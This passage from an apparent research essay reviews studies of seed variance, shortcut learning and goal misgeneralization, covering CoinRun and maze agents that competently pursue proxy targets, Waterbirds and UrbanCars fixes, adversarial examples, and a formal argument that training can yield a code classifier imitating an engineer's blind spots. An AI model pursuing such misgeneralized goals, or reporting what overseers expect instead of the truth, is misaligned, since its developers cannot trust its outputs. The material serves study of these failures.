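The variation in accuracy between training runs is often small. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a thousand copies of a smaller ImageNet classifier. After removing the noise from using a finite test set, Jordan estimated that the copies' true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.034 percentage points on ordinary pictures. On a set of sketches it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as much. Jordan did not know why variation rises with distribution shift, but few developers would worry about a quarter of a point.

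The benchmark paper *WILDS* (2020) reports little extra variation between runs under shift for most of its datasets. The standard deviation averaged 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 points without it. Each WILDS dataset includes training examples from several sources, such as different hospitals, and a separate set of shifted examples for choosing among models. The paper suggests that these features may explain the weak effect, which would support fixing the data.

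In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a much larger effect in speech recognition. They used 460 hours of read audiobooks to fine-tune a speech recognizer built on a language model, with six random seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. A developer who chose the version with the best audiobook score would have chosen the one that did worst on Common Voice.

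This experiment isolates the learner unusually well. All six versions started from identical weights and trained on the same recordings, so the seed could affect the results only through the order of the recordings and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout off, 78% of the variation in the main fairness measure remained. The order of the recordings is the most likely remaining cause, although the researchers did not control for tiny differences in how the hardware adds numbers. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal this cause, and no order is more correct than another, even if the order counts as part of the data.

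More data helped somewhat. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered more than the design choice the team compared it with on only 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. But on their main measure, the gap between ethnic groups, two systems still had to differ by 0.28 to exceed the variation between seeds, only slightly less than the earlier 0.30. The study covers one family of models, and six runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds.

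Medical imaging researchers have begun to treat this variation as a problem for published comparisons. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to the usual statistical test and finds that more evidence is then needed to claim that one model beats another.

### Equally skilled agents that want different objects

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied what a system learns to pursue, rather than how often it is right. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Following up an earlier maze experiment, they trained agents to reach a yellow line, then put them in mazes with two other objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem. They trained 100 agents in each setting, varying only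 the random seed from one agent to the next.

Most agents stayed competent. A trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, while one moving at random took 96. In the test with the red line, most agents went for the yellow gem, which suggests they had learned to look for the color. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

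The explanation appears to be how computers store color. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and the agents received red, green and blue as separate channels. An agent could find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training distinguished the two methods. An agent that relied on green would later choose a green line. In mazes with a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and an agent's choice there partly predicted whether it would choose a yellow gem over a red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

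Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and looked for unusual cases. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but was still highly capable. A developer who trained only a handful of agents would almost certainly never see such a case.

The seed determined both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the agents did not see exactly the same data. The experiment therefore does not completely isolate the learner, and it is weaker than the speech study in this respect. The channel explanation is incomplete. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background had only one channel to use, so they should all have chosen a red gem over a yellow line, or shown no preference, since both objects are visible in the red channel. Instead they split roughly evenly between the two objects, and the researchers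 could not explain why.

### Is ambiguous data defective data?

A defender of the data explanation can accept all these results and argue that if the examples fit two rules, the examples are at fault, because a good dataset would have ruled out the wrong one. Underspecification would then be another data defect, like wrong labels or missing cases.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, provide the best evidence for this reply. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, the correct rule of English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules agree on most simple sentences but differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

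The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the researchers varied which statements these were. When none of them had a clause in the middle, like the one in the unicorn sentence, all 50 models failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them had one, the models strongly favored the correct rule. Every model scored 100% on the ordinary test in both cases. The copied statements contain no information about how to form a question, yet they largely determined which rule the models learned. This strongly supports the causal claim, because changing the data was enough to change the rule.

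The same study shows a limit of this reply. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of statement, some training runs never settled on a rule. The rest scored either 100% or 0% on sentences where the rules give different answers, depending on the seed. For such a mixture, we can infer the odds of each rule from the data, but not which one a particular model has learned. The models were tiny and the language was artificial, with a vocabulary of 72 words, so the odds in larger systems could be quite different.

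No finite dataset can remove the ambiguity altogether if the learner is free to return any function. If a classifier $f$ fits every example, changing its answer on one input that is missing from the dataset gives a new classifier that fits the examples exactly as well. With $N$ possible inputs, two possible labels and $n$ distinct labeled inputs, $2^{N-n}$ classifiers fit perfectly. Even for black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, $N$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, so a trillion examples would leave nearly all the inputs unlabeled. Unlimited data from $P$ would not remove the ambiguity either, because it would never include the inputs that $P$ does not produce.

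The defender can fairly object that nobody worries about these freak classifiers, because training does not return a network that recognizes every cow except one particular cow on one particular day. But it is the learner's inductive bias, not the data, that excludes them. A finite dataset can be sufficient for a restricted learner, as two points are for a learner that considers only straight lines, but the restriction does not come from the data.

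A dataset needs to rule out only the wrong rules that the learner is likely to return and that would matter in deployment. This is a sensible aim, and developers can often achieve it. But they have to know which wrong rules their learner is likely to return, and they can't learn that from the dataset.

In one example from D'Amour's team, calling the data defective seems especially strained. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from this period can be used to estimate the growth rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does 0.4 with 10 days. In the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once and the second with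 about 40%. The team found values of $\beta$ and $D$ that fit the same early counts but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

The early counts in this simulation are perfectly accurate, and more counts from the same weeks would not help. Epidemiologists deal with the problem by using outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious. Even if one calls that "more data", someone first has to understand the model well enough to work out that $D$ is what's missing. D'Amour and Heller (2021) make the same point about machine learning in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, where they say that pipelines without explicit defects can still return models that behave unexpectedly.

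### When the data favors the right rule

A model can learn a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts the label better in the dataset, so ambiguity is not the whole problem. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar has already given one example, and *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler one. It needs only a linear classifier rather than a neural network. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

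Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and 300 numbers as input. One number is the label itself, so a classifier using only this number would never be wrong. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and matches the label's sign in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 numbers are random noise. Puli's team trained the classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label's sign only 10% of the time. The classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than guessing.

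The cause is the way standard training chooses among classifiers that fit the training data perfectly. A classifier's margin on an example is its output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. With the usual loss, training on data like this tends toward the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the perfect feature, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds as much margin as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut gets the exceptions wrong, but the classifier can fit those few examples by using the 298 noise inputs to memorize them. Memorizing them doesn't help with new exceptions, and the classifier got only about 30% of those right in the test.

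Puli and colleagues fixed the classifier by changing the loss, not the data. Relying on the shortcut produces large margins where it agrees with the label and small ones where it does not, whereas the perfect feature gives every example the same margin. So they designed losses that penalize margins that are too large as well as too small. They proved that in their linear example, when there are more training examples than input dimensions, a classifier with equal margins on all the training examples must use only the perfect feature. On several image and language tasks, the new losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts and matched or outperformed two-stage training methods that need more compute.

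The title *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* slightly overstates the case. Without the shift, the shortcut would have done much less harm, and the theorem applies only when the exceptions are few compared with the number of noise inputs. The failure would no longer be guaranteed if a developer collected enough exceptions, or noticed the oversized input and scaled it down. But the training data had no wrong labels and contained a feature that predicted the label perfectly, so a developer who checked only whether the examples favored the intended rule would have found nothing to fix.

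## Why do classifiers seem to have no goals that could go wrong?

Like the linear classifier that Puli's team trained, a cow classifier only does arithmetic. It takes in a photograph and returns a label. It plans nothing, and its labels don't affect which photographs it receives next. Once someone has described which photographs get which labels, saying that the classifier is "aiming" at grass seems to add nothing. On this view, the goal explanation is uninformative for classifiers rather than false, and people who mostly build classifiers have little reason to think of it.

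MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give this view some formal support in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimizes some quantity than by assuming that it chooses at random, and they prove that the measure is zero for any quantity the choices cannot affect. A classifier's label cannot change whether a photograph contains a cow, so by this measure the classifier has no goal concerning cows. It does affect its own labels, and one could say that its goal is to output "cow" for green fields. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic system gets the maximum score for goals about its own outputs if those goals can be arbitrarily complicated, so attributing such a goal to the classifier does not distinguish it from other deterministic systems.

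### Agents and devices

The standard definition of goal misgeneralization needs a kind of evidence that a classifier hardly provides. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives this definition, building on a distinction between devices and agents in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). We describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it optimizes. A thrown stone is easier to treat as a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path more easily than a supposed desire to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

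In reinforcement learning, the developer trains a system to earn a reward $R$, the intended objective. The developer then puts the system in a changed environment and records a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of this trajectory. For the agent explanation, they list the objectives the system might have, give each a prior probability $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, and ask how likely the trajectory would be if the system pursued that objective. The weighted average is the agent mixture:

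$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

For the device explanation, they do the same with policies, which are rules that give an action for each observation. They average the trajectory's probability under each policy, weighting each policy by its prior probability, to get the device mixture, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

A system undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, meaning that the agent mixture explains its behavior better than the device mixture does. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which objective it is probably pursuing. If reward is low but the device mixture explains the behavior better, the system is no longer competent.

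A simplified example shows how much evidence a path can contain. Suppose a system takes ten steps through a maze of 100 squares and ends in a corner with no reward. At each step it has four possible moves, only one of which is on the shortest route to the corner, and it makes that move every time.

Suppose the agent mixture treats each of the 100 squares as equally likely to be the objective, and an agent makes the best move with probability 0.9. If the objective is the corner, the probability of ten best moves is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The corner therefore contributes about 0.0035 to the mixture, and the other squares can only add to this. Suppose the device mixture treats every policy as equally likely, and all the squares along the path look different. Each observed move then has probability 1/4, so the whole path has probability $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. The agent explanation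 is better by a factor of about 3,700.

The answer changes if the path runs down a straight corridor where every square looks the same. A policy then needs only one instruction, "go right", to produce all ten moves, so the device mixture gives the path a probability of 1/4 and is favored by a factor of about 70. Reaching a place efficiently is therefore weak evidence of a goal if a simple reaction would lead there too.

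Langosco's team ran a fuller version of this calculation on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. A walker that kept going to the goal's old location after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A walker that knew only one route, and wandered at random when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07. The definition separates these cases as intended, but the researchers wrote both walkers by hand. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For the agents they trained, they instead proposed objectives that fit the behavior.

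### What a single label can show

The cow classifier gives us almost nothing to apply the same test to. This is an inference from the definition, not a result that Langosco's team reports.

A label is a path of one step with two options. If all policies are equally likely, the device mixture gives the observed label a probability of 1/2. The agent mixture can't give it more than 1, so one label can favor the agent explanation by a factor of at most 2, compared with about a million for ten moves with four options each. Even the factor of 2 requires knowing the objective in advance. Suppose the classifier's objective is equally likely to be detecting the animal's shape or detecting the background. For a cow on a beach, the shape objective predicts "cow" and the background objective predicts "no cow", so the agent mixture gives each label a probability of 1/2, as the device mixture does.

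A thousand labels would show that a classifier is systematic, but not that it has a goal. A device needs only the instruction "if there is grass, answer 'cow'" to produce them all, just as it needs only "go right" in the corridor. The objective "answer 'cow' when there is grass" only restates this rule. In the maze, by contrast, the objective of reaching the corner predicts different moves from different squares, and a new route if someone moves a wall.

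A system without visible plans may still have a goal. Orseau's team mentions the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose a strong move without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive. Yet describing it as wanting to win is far shorter than listing its weights. Unlike a classifier's label, each move changes the network's next input.

Even a one-off choice can come from an explicit objective. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that picks one flight from a list for a traveler, Alice. It scores each flight by price, number of stops and whether it flies at night, then picks the highest score. In both training examples, Alice chose the only nonstop flight, which happened to be at night. A score that favors expensive night flights fits both choices, although Alice dislikes both features. The assistant maps a list to an answer,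 as a classifier does, but anyone can read its objective in its code. Nobody can check a neural network for an objective this way, so we have to rely more on the test from behavior.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test for goal-directedness is objective, because such tests only measure how well a formal model fits the system. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so we cannot distinguish aiming for the hole from moving at random. Whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model its choices. If they are right, the claim that a classifier has no goal also depends on the model we choose, as does the claim that a maze agent has one. We can still ask whether attributing a goal to a system helps predict what it does in new situations.

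### Competent agents with the wrong target

Langosco's team trained agents on several simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. The team modified the games so that, in training, an unintended objective would earn as much reward as the intended one, or nearly as much.

| Game | In training | In testing | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
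| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line in a random place | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Chests outnumber keys two to one | Keys outnumber chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

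In CoinRun, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way past the coin, so it had kept its skills. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and found that the original agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so these agents apparently hit the coin only by accident.

The agent in the keys game received a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In testing it collected twice as many keys as it could use. Sometimes it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. Langosco's team suggests that keys were an easier target to learn because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

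The goals are less clear-cut than they look in the table. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level could be heading for the final wall or just going right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, which supports "going right". But the training method uses two networks, one to choose actions and one to estimate future reward. The second network's estimates were highest at the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies, and it isn't obvious which should count as the system's goal.

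The preference for color in the maze is also less general than it appears from the 89% figure. That figure comes from 102 trials, excluding cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, and later runs with many seeds produced more varied preferences. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than color in its mazes.

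Their study also provides the best evidence that a goal description can be useful. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors, with some agents trained on two targets in turn. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and gave each object a score for how strongly the agent preferred it. When fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. The scores summarized most of each agent's behavior, even though nothing in training required consistent preferences between objects the agent had never seen together.

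Brown and Young also predicted such preferences from the agents' training histories, which fits the data explanation. When two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the training stages could considerably change the final preferences, so the history includes the order of training as well as the tasks.

Changing the training levels also changed the goals. Langosco's team found that CoinRun agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place, and that a larger share helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of training levels was enough for agents to find it anywhere in testing. In the maze with cheese, however, agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

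The data and goal explanations overlap here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines goal misgeneralization as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, and uses the coin as its example. But Langosco and colleagues point out that varied environments and proxies are both common in realistic tasks. They conclude that whether the failure happens depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm.

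### A definition that includes classifiers

Reinforcement learning lets us separate skills from goals. Roughly, skill is knowing how the environment responds to actions, and the goal is what the system uses this knowledge to obtain. A cow classifier has only a mapping from photographs to labels. When it misses a cow on a beach, it may be unable to recognize the animal there, or it may be able to but choose the label by whether the photograph shows grass. Langosco's team says that these two failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning.

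Shah and colleagues nevertheless define goal misgeneralization for any learned function. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, to do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it does the task well there without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

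Researchers trained an agent to visit colored spheres in a particular order, which it could do by following a bot that knew the order. When they replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and collected penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization, because the agent was still competent but pursued the wrong goal.

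Requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal improves on the earlier definition, under which an agent that cannot see coins but runs competently to the end of the level would count as misgeneralizing its goal. Shah's team would call this a capability failure.

The broader definition also covers familiar failures of classifiers. A skin-cancer classifier that responds to rulers in the pictures has the misgeneralized goal of detecting rulers, and a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the background has the goal of detecting snow. The definition also suggests retraining the cow classifier on beach pictures to see how many it needs. If a few are enough, it probably already had the ability to recognize cows but was relying on something else. If it needs as many as a new model would, it lacked that ability. The data explanation gives no reason to ask which is true.

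Used this way, "goal" means much less. "It detects snow" means no more than "it answers 'wolf' when there is snow", so the original complaint about goal talk still applies. The researchers' summary of four image classifiers lists "image feature detection" as the capability of every one. They call their notion of capability provisional, and it doesn't specify how much tuning counts as a little. Whether a classifier has a misgeneralized goal or a missing skill could therefore depend on where one draws that line.

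### Bugs or features?

Adversarial examples are the hard case that Langosco's team mentions. These are pictures that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but which a classifier gets wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such errors often result from the classifier being good at what training rewarded, even though they look like incompetence.

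"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on pictures from CIFAR-10. The researchers altered each training picture until a standard classifier assigned it to a new category, then gave it that category's label. A picture labeled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when the new categories were picked at random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed scheme, such as relabeling every dog as a cat. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%.

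The result from the fixed scheme is more telling, because everything a person could see in those pictures pointed to the wrong label. The classifier must have learned from the invisible alterations, which must therefore contain patterns that also accompany the categories in ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the label but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. A classifier that relies on them uses any feature that improves its accuracy, and it fails only because people expected it to use features they can see.

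So this could be a failure of aim, in which the classifier competently follows a proxy. But the researchers also attribute the vulnerability partly to the dataset. When they rebuilt the images to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant classifier uses, ordinary training on those images produced a classifier that was also somewhat resistant.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this experiment and found that the resistance was weak. Under a fairly strong attack, the classifier trained on the rebuilt pictures got 2.0% right, while one trained directly on attacked pictures got 61.6%. They also found that the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features, so rebuilding them had not fully removed the problem from the data.

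Crawford and colleagues' main finding is that some adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data ("features"), while others exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights ("bugs"). For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way with different seeds. An alteration that fooled the first network probably used patterns in the data if it also changed the other networks' answers, and probably used a blind spot if it didn't. Weak attacks often exploited blind spots, while stronger ones mostly used patterns in the data. When the researchers designed alterations to fool only one network, random changes such as flipping or cropping the picture restored the original label about 86% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time under the same changes.

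The same classifier can fail on one altered picture because it competently follows a proxy, and on another because its competence breaks down. The researchers had to compare several trained networks to tell which had happened. They expect many cases to lie in between, so this comparison won't always give a clear answer.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, approach the problem from the side of training and ask which goals it could have distinguished. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of distributions available for training, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other objective. Training is ambiguous between the two if, under every distribution in $\mathcal{S}$, the same policies are optimal for both:

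$$\Pi^*_{U}(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde U}(\sigma) \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The objectives $U$ and $\tilde U$ diverge substantially if, under some distribution, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. In CoinRun, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level can't be distinguished by behavior until the coin moves.

The paper proves that if a training method could return any system that performs optimally throughout $\mathcal{S}$, and training is ambiguous between two such objectives, then the method could return a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a system that is always optimal for $\tilde U$ is also optimal for $U$ in training. The result depends heavily on the premise that the method could return any such system. Real training methods have inductive biases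 that favor some optimal systems over others, so the result shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is.

The formal account also covers classifiers. One of its examples is a system that labels code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The labels perfectly fit both the goal of saying whether the code is correct and the goal of saying what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different labels only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

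Like the cow classifier, the code classifier doesn't plan or affect anything, and someone inspecting its training data would find no wrong labels. Only code that the engineer would label wrongly could separate the goal of labelling code correctly from the goal of imitating the engineer, so more labels from the same engineer would not help. Friedl and colleagues also consider an engineer whose training labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern. Any system that does as well as possible in training must then imitate the engineer, so blaming the labels is entirely reasonable.

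Describing an aim is more useful for a network that predicts the engineer than for a classifier that detects grass, even if both descriptions could be called rules. Anyone who knows the grass rule can predict how the classifier will label a picture of an empty pasture without mentioning aims. The rule by which a network imitates an engineer would be hard to write out, but a developer can use a short description of its aim to predict which faults it is likely to miss.

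## What does it prove when changing the data fixes the failure?

The best practical argument for blaming the data is that changing the data often fixes the failure. But if adding beach pictures fixes the cow classifier, that doesn't by itself prove the data was at fault. Other changes might have fixed the classifier too, and the new pictures might have helped only because of something the developer didn't change. Results on Waterbirds, a benchmark that closely resembles the cow example, are relevant to both possibilities.

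### Four ways to fix Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds cut from photographs onto pictures of land or water. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

| | On land | On water |
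|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these pictures right, but none of the 240 mismatched ones. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

The simplest fix is to balance the groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of doing this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Subsampling discards pictures until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves only 224 of the 4,795. Reweighting keeps all the pictures but draws equally often from each group, so each waterbird on land comes up more than 60 times as often as each landbird on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1% with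 subsampling and to 87.6% with reweighting. The classifier did better with less than 5% of the data, so Idrissi's team questions the usual advice to "just collect more data". Pretraining the network on ImageNet helped.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on the unbalanced pictures in the usual way, then retrained only its last layer, which combines the features from earlier layers into a score for each label. For the retraining, they used a small balanced set that the network had not seen. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method is not purely a data fix, because it also changes which weights the training adjusts.

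Retraining one layer was enough because the network had already learned to recognize the birds. Kirichenko's team trained another network without any mismatched pictures, and its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on balanced data. The network could mostly recognize the birds, but had relied on the backgrounds instead. The team found similar results on simpler pictures without any pretraining, except when the shortcut was perfectly reliable and much simpler than the intended feature.

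Two other fixes create the missing pictures. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg proposed the first, counterfactual editing, in 2021. For each picture, they make one copy that keeps the bird but changes the surroundings, and another that removes the bird and fills in the hole. Training raises the probability of the correct label on the first copy and lowers it on the second. The second fix, augmentation, adds altered copies of the training pictures under their original labels. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a detector on 287 pictures with the bird's position roughly marked. They used it to cut out all the birds and paste them onto other backgrounds at random. They also ran the earlier methods on the same type of network, with and without the 240 mismatched pictures.

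| Method | Worst-group accuracy, all pictures | Worst-group accuracy, no mismatched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Counterfactual editing | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping (best variant) | 93.8% | 92.2% |

On the original task, background swapping is less than a percentage point better than the 92.9% that Kirichenko's team reported in 2022. The recent progress is in the harder case, where last-layer retraining fails because there is no balanced set to retrain on. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, got similar results, 93.2% and 92.7%, with a newer model trained on images and their captions.

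### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds is an easy case in one respect, because it has a single deliberate shortcut that everyone who works on it knows about. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. A classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car stands in front of an urban or country background, with an urban or country object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

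Li's team tried subsampling with labels for one cue or for both. The last three columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as in training.

| Groups balanced by | Accuracy on the training mixture | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
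| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Background and object | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the objects removed the classifier's dependence on them but made the drop on unusual backgrounds nearly four times as large, probably because the background still matched the car in 95% of the remaining pictures and so became the most useful easy cue. Balancing the backgrounds had the opposite effect, although it helped when both cues were misleading. Balancing both worked, but accuracy on the training mixture fell to 71.1%, probably because so few pictures were left. Last-layer retraining had a milder side effect but was a weaker fix. Even with labels for both cues, accuracy still fell by 45.2 points when both were unusual.

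Some methods try to find the groups without labels. One trains a first model briefly, assumes that the pictures it gets wrong are those where the shortcut fails, and gives them more weight when training a second model. On UrbanCars, the result depended on how long the first model trained. After one pass through the data, the first model relied mainly on the background, so the second model came to depend less on backgrounds and more on objects. After two passes, the effect reversed.

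Li's team reduced the drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture and combining the layers' outputs. But the developer still has to know which shortcuts exist before altering the pictures, and discovering them can take a long time. The team also noticed that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to ordinary test pictures cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on watermarked copies removed most of this drop, but ImageNet had been in use for more than a decade before the team noticed the watermark.

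Other shortcuts are hard to see even when looking through all the pictures. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) studied shortcuts based on spatial frequencies, the wave patterns that make up a picture, from broad ones that carry overall shapes to fine ones that carry textures. For each of ten ImageNet categories, they found the 5% of frequencies that mattered most to a network, then removed all the others from the test pictures. A small network still recognized 80% of the zebras, but it also labeled 12% of the other pictures "zebra". It had apparently learned to treat a narrow set of frequencies as a sign of zebras.

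A larger network relied less on the zebra shortcut (16% and 5%), but it acquired one for airliners. When only the airliner frequencies were left in the pictures, it recognized 54% of airliners and labeled 22% of other pictures as airliners, compared with 8% and 0.4% for the small network. Augmentation had similarly mixed effects. Training the small network on pictures with altered textures almost eliminated the zebra shortcut, but in the corresponding test for "Siamese cat", the share of other pictures given that label rose from 4% to 55%. Another augmentation method weakened the small network's main shortcuts without removing them. Wang and colleagues give one figure per network, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

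Even the balancing methods that don't use group labels in training depend on someone knowing the groups. Idrissi's team chose the settings for every method by its worst-group accuracy on a labeled validation set, a separate set of pictures used to compare models. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over four benchmarks. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, a 2026 paper, still sorts rival methods by whether they need group labels in the training data, in the validation data or not at all. In a comparison table in *SAGE* (2026), a method that needs no group labels scores 88.7% on Waterbirds, against 92.9% for last-layer retraining.

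### From a remedy to a cause

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood observed that people tend to call a condition the cause when they can control it. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he imagined a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The driver thinks the cause was taking the corner too fast, the county surveyor thinks it was the road surface, and the manufacturer thinks it was the car's design. Each picks the condition they could have changed, and all three can be right.

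Someone who builds classifiers is in a similar position. If the architecture and loss function come ready-made, the training photographs are the easiest thing to change, so the builder blames them for the failure.

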